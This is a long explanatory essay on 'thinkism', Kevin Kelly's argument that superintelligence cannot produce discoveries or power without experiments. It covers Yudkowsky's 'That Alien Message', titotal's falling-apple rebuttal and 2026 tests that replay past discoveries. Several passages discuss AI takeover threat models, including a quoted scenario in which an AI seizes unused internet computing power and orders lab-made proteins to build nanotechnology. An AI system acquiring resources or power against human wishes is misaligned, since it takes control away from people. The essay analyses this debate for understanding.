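# Thinkism: can intelligence produce power without resources and experiments?

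## What is thinkism, and what was Kevin Kelly arguing against?

Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, without experiments, equipment or physical work. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word as a criticism in *Thinkism*, a post of 29 September 2008 on his blog The Technium. He was arguing against a forecast, popular among technologists, that a machine smarter than any human would cure disease, end ageing and remake industry almost as soon as it existed. Kelly accepted that someone could build such a machine, but denied that these advances would follow at once, because science and engineering also require experiments, instruments and construction, which take time however smart the machine is. Other writers have since extended his argument to power as well as knowledge, and take it as a reason to doubt that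 a superior AI could seize control of the world.

### The Singularity

The forecast was called "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He drew an analogy with evolution to argue that the consequences would be fast. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection allows, and natural selection has to test every variant in the world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a machine running such mental trials at far higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals. Kelly would later dispute Vinge's assumption that trials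 in the head can replace trials in the world.

Vinge also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase now refers to any supposed feedback loop in which AI improves AI, with each round making the next faster or larger. A machine like Good's is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. Vinge asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after its arrival, and answered that the human era would be over.

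The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the idea to a much larger readership. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently transforms human life, and in which people live as long as they want. His prologue comes close to stating thinkism as a belief. As a boy he read the Tom Swift Jr. novels, whose hero retreats to a basement laboratory and thinks his way out of every danger. Kurzweil wrote that he still believed their moral, that for any problem, whether in business, health or science, there is an idea that will overcome it and people can find it. He added that they must then put the idea into practice, so he is a less clear example of thinkism than Kelly's treatment suggests.

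Kurzweil did not predict an instant change either. He set the date of the Singularity in the mid-2040s because, according to AI Impacts' summary of his forecast, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the computing capacity humanity produces each year to be a billion times more powerful by then than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute.

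A better fit for Kelly's complaint came from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked towards smarter-than-human AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kelly quoted a passage from its essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity" that follows such an AI through its first few days:

1. Within hours the AI absorbs all the unused computing power on the internet.
2. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, which means working out what shape a given chain of amino acids will curl into.
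3. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides (short protein chains) for customers.
4. Two days later FedEx delivers the proteins. Mixed together, they assemble themselves into a tiny device, controlled by sound, that can build more advanced nanotechnology, or machinery on the scale of molecules.

Only the second step is pure thought. The others need computers for the AI to occupy, laboratories that accept its orders, a courier, and someone to mix the contents of the vials. In the story, the design works the first time, and nobody has to discard a failed batch and start again.

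Kelly focused on another remark in the essay, that humans too could probably overcome the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it". If centuries of thinking would be enough, the problem requires only thinking, and a fast enough mind could solve it in an afternoon. Kelly called this inference thinkism.

A device like the one in the story would give its owner power as well as cures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could prevail over all opposition. The Institute's circle was thinking about power on that scale from the start. *The Plan to Singularity*, which the Institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote around 2000, gives the movement's goal as the existence of at least one transhuman being "with enough power to prevent catastrophe".

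### The essay of 2008

Kelly had already argued with Kurzweil in a 2006 essay on The Technium, where he pointed out that the graphs in Kurzweil's book would show a singularity at "now" no matter when someone drew them, because exponential growth looks that way on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, and not a point of infinity.

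By 2008 Kelly had turned from the curves to the mechanism. He asked readers to suppose that on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, everyone agrees that a smarter-than-human AI has appeared on the web. His answer to what would happen the next day was "Not much." His reasons amount to four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

Kelly wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the world's scientific papers and thinking about them, and that thought alone would not reveal how cells age. It is hard to dispute that reasoning can draw out what the data imply but cannot supply an observation nobody has made. How much the existing papers imply is a separate question. Kelly judged that humanity lacks the data to come close to solving death, but he gave no evidence for this.

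*Experiments take calendar time.* Kelly meant the time a physical process takes, however fast anyone thinks about it. Nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell, so most experiments on living things last days, months or years. To learn whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice, a researcher has to wait for the mice to die. Kelly expected "many generations of experiments on living organisms" before anyone achieved immortality. If each round of experiments depends on the result of the last, a faster thinker shortens only the gaps between rounds. He did not estimate the number of rounds, though that number determines whether the delay is five years or a hundred.

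*Simulations need checking against the things they simulate.* Kelly granted that researchers would one day simulate a whole cell and run the simulation much faster than a real cell. But if a program predicts in a minute what a cell will do over a year, somebody must still watch a cell for a year to find out whether the prediction was right.

*Thought without work yields "thoughts but not results".* This claim would hold even if the other three failed, because an AI with a perfect theory and blueprint would still need a person or machine to build the thing. Kelly's example was that no AI could get nuclear fusion working within a day by thinking about all past experiments on fission.

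Kelly also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That is too strong, since smarter physicists might find something new in existing collider data. The example also differs from the case of ageing. Cells are cheap to study but slow to give results, whereas a collider gives results quickly once it is running but costs enormous sums and takes years to build.

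Kelly was arguing against the idea of an instant Singularity, in which discoveries pour out "the minute, hour, day or year" after a machine at least as smart as humans arrives. He saw nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent people from building such a machine, and probably one smarter than themselves. He thought it might well appear before 2045 and bet that it would come from Google. He expected it to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would ask.

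Kelly's opening line made a stronger claim, that readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetime. Nothing in the essay supports a delay that long. Experiments that take months or years rule out enormous change within days, but not within twenty years, especially if an AI could run many of them at once.

### From "no instant results" to "no power"

In the 2008 essay, Kelly does not mention money, armies or conquering the world. Other people extended his argument to these subjects, sometimes crediting the extension to him. In an undated blog post, *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*, Nick Porcino summarised him as showing that a very smart AI "can't just up and think its way to taking over the world", and added his own objection about energy. Michael Anissimov, who disagreed with Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013), interpreted him as denying that an AI could quickly build infrastructure that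 would transform the world.

Extending Kelly's argument to power requires a premise he never stated, that an AI's power would come from new technology. If so, and if new technology has to wait for experiments, power has to wait too. Believers in the Singularity had supplied that premise themselves. In his early *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI would at first have a fixed ceiling on its computing power, even if that ceiling was the whole internet. The sharp rise would come only once the AI could advance technology, for instance by improving circuits or solving protein folding. He and Nate Soares still hold a version of this view. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect "a great deal of AI's power" to come from its ability to advance science and technology.

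Even if the premise is true, it implies only that an AI would gain power late. To argue that it would never gain power, a sceptic needs a further claim, such as that people would use the delay to stop the AI, or that some necessary input would stay out of its reach. Later critics of takeover stories, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI might come to control the world against human wishes, make the second kind of claim. They argue that these stories simply assume the AI gets the money, tools and helpers it needs. The premise may also be false, which would weaken the sceptic's case. People have taken power with weapons, wealth and followers that already existed, and an AI might be able to do the same without a scientific discovery.

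### The essay of 2017 and Felten's reply

In April 2017, Kelly used the word "thinkism" in an argument about AI takeover, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, first published in the online magazine *Backchannel*. He was answering the question he heard most often at his talks, whether AIs would become so much smarter than people that they would take all the jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. He argued that this fear depends on five assumptions for which nobody has evidence, and he offered a counter-claim to each.

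| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than humans, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials |
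| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Thinkism appears in the last row. Kelly now defined it as the fallacy that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress, and repeated the cases of ageing, fusion and the collider almost word for word. He also strengthened his point about simulation, arguing that a model can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, so a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Simplified models can still help researchers choose which experiments are worth doing.

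His most important addition was the argument that inventing new kinds of minds is also an experimental science, which needs data and trial and error as well as intelligence. People who expect an intelligence explosion picture an AI that thinks hard and invents a smarter AI, which then does the same. In 2008 Kelly had used his argument against claims about what a superintelligence could do for medicine and physics. Here he applied it to the feedback loop that was supposed to produce the superintelligence.

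In 2008 Kelly had conceded that a machine "smarter than us" was probable, but he now called the comparison meaningless. He still put the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero and supported efforts to build friendly AI. But he compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which he thought justified some preparation and should not be a basis for policy in general.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argued that a superintelligence could exist even if all five counter-claims were true, because it would only need to outperform people, not be human-like or unlimited. To answer the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, he used the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes several distinct skills, including running,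 throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is plainly better at the job than Felten because each is better at all of these skills, and a mind could be smarter than a human in the same way. He expected machines to pull ahead gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than on a single day.

A reader in a Boing Boing discussion of the essay made a similar point by quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which already requires superiority in "practically every field", including social skills. Another objection in the discussion was that an AI could be extremely dangerous even if Kelly were right about everything on his list.

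These replies seriously weaken Kelly's attempt to rule out superintelligence by definition. They barely address thinkism, because Felten did not comment on the fifth counter-claim. A mind that surpasses every human in every dimension might still have to wait for the results of experiments on mice.

### Kelly in 2025 and 2026

Kelly has kept the original essay online. His site's record shows that the post was edited on 21 November 2025, but the passages Anissimov quoted more than a decade earlier are unchanged except for one spelling.

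Kelly seems to have given some ground on the related question of the Singularity. In early 2026 a reader of his Substack newsletter objected that a singularity had never been a matter of growth rates, but meant a sudden change in the rules by which people and systems coordinate, like a phase change in physics. In a reply, apparently Kelly's own, the writer agreed, admitted having confused the Singularity with an intelligence explosion, and added that such a transition could come "any day now". Abrupt change of this kind does not require a superintelligence, so the concession is compatible with everything Kelly wrote about experiments. Another commenter on the same page stated the argument against thinkism more exactly than Kelly had, writing that even an ideal intelligence, one that draws every valid inference from the available information, cannot know things for which there is no evidence.

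Kelly's post of 17 August 2026, "Without a theory of intelligence", is more tentative than his 2017 essay. He writes that nobody knows what intelligence is, whether it is one thing or several, or how close present AI systems come to the physical limit of their hardware. He hopes AI will serve researchers as the microscope once did, by letting them take minds apart and run endless experiments on them. He thinks a theory of intelligence would require building things in order to understand them, which fits his old view that thought needs experiment. But experiments on artificial minds run inside computers, where they need chips and electricity and don't have to wait for living cells, so the calendar-time argument applies to them much more weakly than to ageing. Kelly does not draw this conclusion. In "Swarm Intelligence", a post of 12 October 2026 listed by the relay service RSS Parrot, he imagines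 a world fifty years from now in which most AI is invisible, and calls it more likely than the "one huge AI in the sky" that most people expect.

Other writers now raise similar doubts without using the word "thinkism". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama opened *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an October 2025 article in the magazine *Persuasion*, by discussing Silicon Valley's reverence for very smart people. Kelly had mocked the same attitude in 2017, when he remarked that the people who believe thinking can solve everything are mostly "guys who like to think". An academic paper, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), examines the claim that it is worth making climate change worse in the short term to develop a superintelligence that will then solve it. The paper concludes that the reasons for believing such a machine is near are too weak to justify taking substantial risks to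 develop it.

### Three questions inside one objection

People who cite thinkism against AI power tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a good enough reasoner could settle the matter from existing evidence. Kelly's remarks about reading all the literature on the body concern this question. Another is whether an AI could obtain the money, machines, materials, permissions and helpers it would need to make new observations or act on old ones. The peptide laboratories in the Singularity Institute's story are one example of these needs, and the collider is another. The third question is how fast things can go once the knowledge and the means are in place. Kelly's chief example of a limit on speed is cell metabolism.

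These answers affect one another. An AI that cannot deduce how cells age from published papers may still find out by experiment if it can obtain laboratories, and then its only obstacle is the time the cells take. An AI that could deduce everything but obtain nothing would be in the position Kelly described, able to think but not to produce results. A slow process matters much more to someone who expects a takeover within a week than to someone worried about the next thirty years.

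## How much could a superintelligence learn from data that already exist?

Kelly believed that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age from the published papers alone. Yudkowsky had suggested otherwise four months before Kelly's essay, in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Its moral is that even the best scientists extract only a tiny part of what their observations could reveal, so a much better reasoner might need far fewer observations.

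### The message in the stars

The people in the story are like us, but their average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second. Some brighten by a factor of exactly 256 and others dim by the same factor. The one-second spacing holds only for observers on Earth. People read the changes as a string of bits, or binary digits.

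Within hours, analysts notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the message almost repeats itself after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups. They conclude that the message is a grid 512 cells wide. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, enough for 256 rows. The whole message is half a megabyte, less than an ordinary phone photograph.

Physicists then spend ten years on this one picture, and two theories remain. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, which is a grid whose cells change according to fixed local rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the picture they have already seen, researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224.

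The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to show that objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, and that none of the leading automaton theories is right. The third picture shows how the motion changes over time, which forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expects.

Yudkowsky then makes his most disputed claim, that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

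At the end of the story, the humans turn out to live inside a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. They escape in three alien days, which last half a billion years for the humans. They do this partly by reading the aliens' physics papers and learning more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. So the humans learn a great deal from a few pictures, but they also rely on experiments that the aliens carried out.

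### The limit on inference

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can support only finite learning. He says that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 hold a share *p* of the probability. A 1 then arrives with probability *p* and eliminates a share 1 − *p*, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − *p* and eliminates a share *p*. The expected share eliminated is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half, when *p* is one half. A very surprising bit can eliminate much more, but such bits are rare.

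Twenty bits can single out one hypothesis among a million if each bit rules out half of those that remain. In principle, the 4,194,304 bits of the message could single out one among 2^4,194,304 hypotheses, a number more than a million digits long. Real data fall far short of this, because redundant bits add no information, and a bit carries none about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect inference is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the data. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the rest. Solomonoff proved that if the shortest program for the true process is *K*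 bits long, the expected total of the squared prediction errors, over an endless run of data, is at most about 0.35*K*. Simple laws therefore take few observations to learn.

No real machine can carry out the method, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an output. Yudkowsky uses it to show how far human scientists are from the limit. He complains that people who hear that inference has a bound assume it lies near the performance they are used to. He is right that we should not assume Einstein got as much from his data as anyone could. But the gap between Einstein and the ideal does not show how much of it a physically possible machine could close. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its observations efficiently.

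Solomonoff's guarantee also covers only forecasts of more data from the same source. A reasoner might predict every later frame from the webcam and still not know what would happen if somebody moved the camera.

### The falling apple

The best-known rebuttal is a 2023 post by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, called *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In it, titotal accepts that a superintelligence would learn an enormous amount from the first few images. One image rules out countless possible worlds. A second, in which the apple has turned slightly, can reveal solid objects in three dimensions, because points near the middle of the apple shift further than points near its edge. A third shows that speed can change. At thirty frames a second, the apple falls about a centimetre further in the second interval than in the first, a difference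 a webcam can record.

After that, the returns shrink quickly. titotal asks what frame 21 would reveal that the first 20 had not. In Yudkowsky's own story, too, the physicists learn little after the third picture. Higher resolution does not help if the extra pixels carry no new information, as in a photograph taken with the lens cap on.

A bigger difficulty is that the video does not isolate the gravitational force. Under Newton's law, any two masses attract each other with a force *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is a constant of nature and *r* is the distance between them. titotal imagines two falling apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. On the video they fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. The post's arithmetic needs correcting, mainly because it does not divide the force by the apple's mass.

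| Quantity | Formula | Figure in the post | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | *Gm*²/*r*² | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | *F*/*m* | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Movement of each apple in ten seconds | ½*at*² | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet, with no other forces | | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The conclusion still holds. If the picture is a metre wide and a thousand pixels across, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 N, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over billions of videos would not solve the problem either, because two apples side by side alter the flow of air between them, which might make them drift together in every video. To measure the attraction between masses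 in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and a closed room to keep out draughts.

Many other theories fit the video. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might carry some hidden property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, so titotal argues that a preference for simple explanations would count against it. The video also doesn't show how the force changes with distance.

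General relativity is even harder to infer, because its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. Astronomers could tell the theories apart because Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38 arcseconds, Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate.) The post ends by revealing that its pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics, made by code that contained neither theory of gravity.

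titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. The post interprets him as expecting the superintelligence to give general relativity a decently high probability after a frame or two, whereas he wrote only that it would be among the hypotheses. titotal considers this weaker reading and sets it aside, on the ground that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. That is a fair point about knowledge someone could act on. It is less fair as a point about research, because somebody who already has the right theory on a short list knows what to measure next.

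### What readers replied

Readers of the post offered several defences of Yudkowsky, the best of which relies on the laws of physics being short. One reader guessed that general relativity and quantum theory together would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images hold a couple of megabytes. On this view, the data are more than enough to pick out the laws, and humans fail to see this only because they can't search all the short programs.

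Another reader pointed out that an inverse-square force is as compatible with Einstein's theory as with Newton's. Newton's theory looks simpler to people who learned it first and find it easier to calculate with, but Solomonoff induction measures simplicity only by program length. A sceptic granted that general relativity might be the simplest explanation for someone who knew everything Einstein knew. But a mind with only three pictures would not need to reconcile gravity with the known behaviour of light, as Einstein did.

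Others thought the apple's fall was the least informative part of the video. Shadows show the direction of the light, water droplets on the apple bend it, and the three colour channels respond differently to it. A reasoner might get from optics to electromagnetism and then to relativity. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and a typical lens and sensor lose most of the fine detail that physicists would want.

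The most damaging reply to the argument from short laws came from a reader who applied Solomonoff induction and pointed out that the laws alone do not predict any pixels. A complete hypothesis must also specify that there is a planet of a certain size, that it has apples, and that a camera is pointing at one of them, which takes far more bits than the laws do. An ideal reasoner might therefore favour odd laws with a simple link to the pixels over the true laws with a complicated one. A defender of the argument guessed that the linking rules would take about a megabyte. If so, a couple of megabytes of highly repetitive pixels would be barely enough even for an ideal reasoner. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that three frames is an exaggeration even on Yudkowsky's own theory.

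### When the data cannot decide

Statisticians call two hypotheses identifiable from a kind of data if data of that kind could in principle distinguish them. If both give the same probability to every result the data could show, they are not identifiable, and no amount of such data changes their relative odds. Intelligence does not help, because the data contain no evidence that favors one over the other.

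The two apples are a milder case, because the attraction Newton's theory predicts does affect the video, but too little to pick out from the breeze and the blur. Better analysis can sometimes recover such a weak signal, but no analysis can distinguish an apple falling in a closed room on Earth from one in a spaceship accelerating at the right rate. Einstein made this second ambiguity the equivalence principle and built general relativity on it. A superintelligence that noticed it in the video would have one of his starting points, though the ambiguity is also compatible with Newton's theory.

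Sometimes it makes no practical difference that data can't show which of two theories is true. Hendrik Lorentz explained the odd behaviour of light with an undetectable medium, the aether, in which moving bodies shrink and moving clocks slow down. Einstein's special relativity (1905) has the same equations and predicts the same measurements without the aether. Physicists chose Einstein's account for its simplicity, but an engineer could build the same machines with either theory.

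The difference matters a lot when hypotheses fit the existing data equally well but predict different results from an intervention. Suppose surveys show that people with low levels of some protein age faster. The shortage may cause the ageing, ageing may cause the shortage, or a third factor may cause both. A drug that raises the protein will slow ageing only if the shortage is a cause. The surveys alone don't show whether it is, so somebody has to change the protein level and measure the effect on ageing.

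Medical journals contain the results of many interventions as well as surveys, so existing data settle some questions about cells but not others. Yudkowsky's theory does not show that existing data settle how ageing works.

### The Higgs boson

Kelly's collider example is a good test, because in one famous case physicists made a prediction long before they had a machine that could check it. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists independently proposed a field that gives certain particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery in 2012, after the laboratory had built the Large Hadron Collider.

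Physicists predicted the Higgs boson from theory, but they needed a collider to show that the theory was right, because before 2012 they had also worked out theories with several such particles and theories with none. The original theory did not fix the particle's mass, so nobody could have calculated it from the equations. By 2011, precise measurements of other particles suggested a mass below about 160 gigaelectronvolts (a proton's is about one), and the collider found it at about 125. Physicists therefore had a correct theory and a rough idea of where to look before the collider found the particle. But many of them admired supersymmetry just as much, and in its first decade the same collider found none of the particles they had hoped for from that theory.

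Einstein's work seems to provide an even better case for pure thought. In *LLMs can't jump*, a Google DeepMind position paper, Zahavy (2026) argues that general relativity cannot have come from generalising over data, because hardly any relevant data existed. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out that Einstein began with principles of symmetry rather than Mercury's orbit, found a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for a test.

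Einstein had few data that bore specifically on general relativity, but he did have Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light, and measurements showing that all bodies fall at the same rate. Both rested on a great deal of experimental work. His case is good evidence that a very able thinker can learn more from old experiments than anyone expected when they were done, but weak evidence that a mind without those experiments could have reached the same theory.

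### Knowledge that nobody has put together

A superintelligence would start with most of what people have written down, which is far more than three pictures of an apple. Anissimov's *Think Twice* tries to show how much an able mind might find there by listing things people could have done long before they did. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. Assyrian craftsmen made a lens about 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. Around 100 BC, Greek engineers built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, and nobody made anything as complex for more than 1,400 years.

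His example of inoculation does not work as he tells it. He cites an Indian text of the eighth century, then dates the knowledge to about 750 BC and counts 2,550 years to the smallpox vaccine of 1796. If the text dates from the eighth century AD, the gap is roughly a thousand years. That is still long, and the other cases show that useful possibilities can lie unused for centuries, but not that thought alone would have been enough, because somebody still had to sew balloons and grind lenses, and discard the ones that failed. We also know in hindsight which neglected ideas were good.

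Anissimov also argues that reaching a conclusion may require very little information. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. But the viewers already knew Napoleon's face and only had to pick it out from the faces they remembered. Someone who knows 5,000 faces needs about 12 bits to identify one of them. Nobody could have drawn Napoleon from those 168 bits without having seen him before. Similarly, an AI system that has absorbed most of recorded science may need very little new data to recognise a case of something it already knows, but much more to learn something nobody has recorded.

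In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published papers can contain undiscovered knowledge. He compared the work of two groups of medical researchers who did not cite each other. One group had found that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The other had found that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold, have thicker blood and platelets that clump more easily. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, which no one had proposed in a paper.

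In 1989 doctors reported a small controlled trial of the idea. Fish oil delayed the symptoms in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. Reading had produced a good treatment idea that specialists had missed, but it still took a trial to find out which patients it helped.

Swanson's method is now called literature-based discovery, and AI can apply it to far more papers than he could read. The difficulty is the number of candidates. The US National Library of Medicine indexes articles under about 30,000 subject headings, which form about 450 million pairs, nearly all of them uninteresting. A stronger reasoner would rank these pairs far better than a simple program does, so researchers would waste fewer experiments.

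The literature also contains only data that somebody has already chosen and cleaned. The sociologist of science Harry Collins illustrates this with BACON, an early AI program said to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. According to Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, after people had done the harder work of separating the pattern from the noise in raw observations. His objection applies less to a system that can read the raw records. A superintelligence could also check published data for mistakes, but it could not recover measurements that nobody wrote down.

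### Replaying past discoveries

Researchers have begun to test how far AI can get using only the evidence available before a great discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

In May 2026, five researchers proposed a more formal version called the Einstein Test. A committee picks a past breakthrough without telling the AI's developers which one. The AI receives only the knowledge available before the breakthrough and a description of the problem scientists faced. It passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

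The Einstein Test, however, lets the AI use experiments as well as thought. The AI may ask for the result of an experiment, and a team of experts must supply it if scientists of the period could have obtained it. If the AI designs its own experiment, the experts must get someone to carry it out. A pass would show that the AI can do what a great scientist does with access to a laboratory. To test Kelly's claim about reading and contemplation, the experts would have to refuse all such requests.

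It is difficult to withhold the answer from a modern model. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a model to act as if its training data ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned from later data. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained one with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. It could write some correct computer programs when given a few example programs and a hundred attempts at each problem, although its training text came from before the digital computer.

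Collections of old text can also contain later knowledge, because some documents are misdated and some scanned books include modern notes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked for this by measuring how improbable its models rated descriptions of historical events. Improbability rose around each model's cutoff date and stayed higher for later events, as it should if the models lack later knowledge. Levine's team was less successful at excluding later knowledge. Their model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, according to a *Nature* feature that 张 (2026) summarised in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

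The feature also covered the most direct attempt so far at a replay. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which leads to the equivalence principle. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and produced plausible imitations of old physics prose.

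This result is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, although a success would have been far more informative. Even the 260 billion tokens used to train Levine's larger historical model are less than a fiftieth of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The evidence of 1900 may have been enough for a better reasoner to find quantum theory, even if such a small model fails to.

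Tests set in invented physics avoid the problem of old text, since nobody has published the answers. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three leading models ten to twelve everyday descriptions of events in worlds with unfamiliar laws. The models had to infer the laws and use them to predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force is proportional to speed, and did equally well with Aristotle's mechanics. They passed none in a more complicated invented world, where they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. Prior knowledge can therefore hinder a model when the true laws are unfamiliar.

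Another team, including the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model learned to predict orbits, but the gravitational laws the researchers obtained from it were wrong and differed between systems. In this case the model was at fault, because the data did contain the law.

Tests on real history can also make memory look like insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the same data, as Einstein's did with Lorentz's. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when the researchers named the historical episode and 48 per cent when they disguised it, which is no better than guessing. Even when relativity was disguised, the model recognised it every time from its formula.

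Zahavy concludes from the case of general relativity that language models are structurally unable to invent new premises, though they could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a test of present models cannot show that different or larger ones would also fail. Shalyt and colleagues, who are more careful, found that no AI had discovered a new principle or mathematical framework in physics by July 2026, but they saw no fundamental limit on machine creativity and cited AI results in mathematics as evidence. They think AI lacks judgement about which ideas are worth years of work.

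They also propose a way to tell whether an AI fails because it reasons poorly or because it lacks evidence. Researchers could test it in artificial worlds with simple hidden laws, and on replays of past discoveries with the answers removed. If it succeeded at both but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the remaining theories might be too complex, or the experiments needed to test them might not yet be possible.

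## Can better thinking reduce the number and duration of experiments?

Better thinking often reduces the number of experiments and sometimes shortens them, but an experiment on a slow process cannot finish before the process does. The delay Kelly expected therefore depends on how many rounds of experiments a problem needs and how long each lasts. Anissimov argued in *Think Twice* that a superintelligence could reduce both.

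### Anissimov's four ways

Anissimov proposed four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from each, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones.

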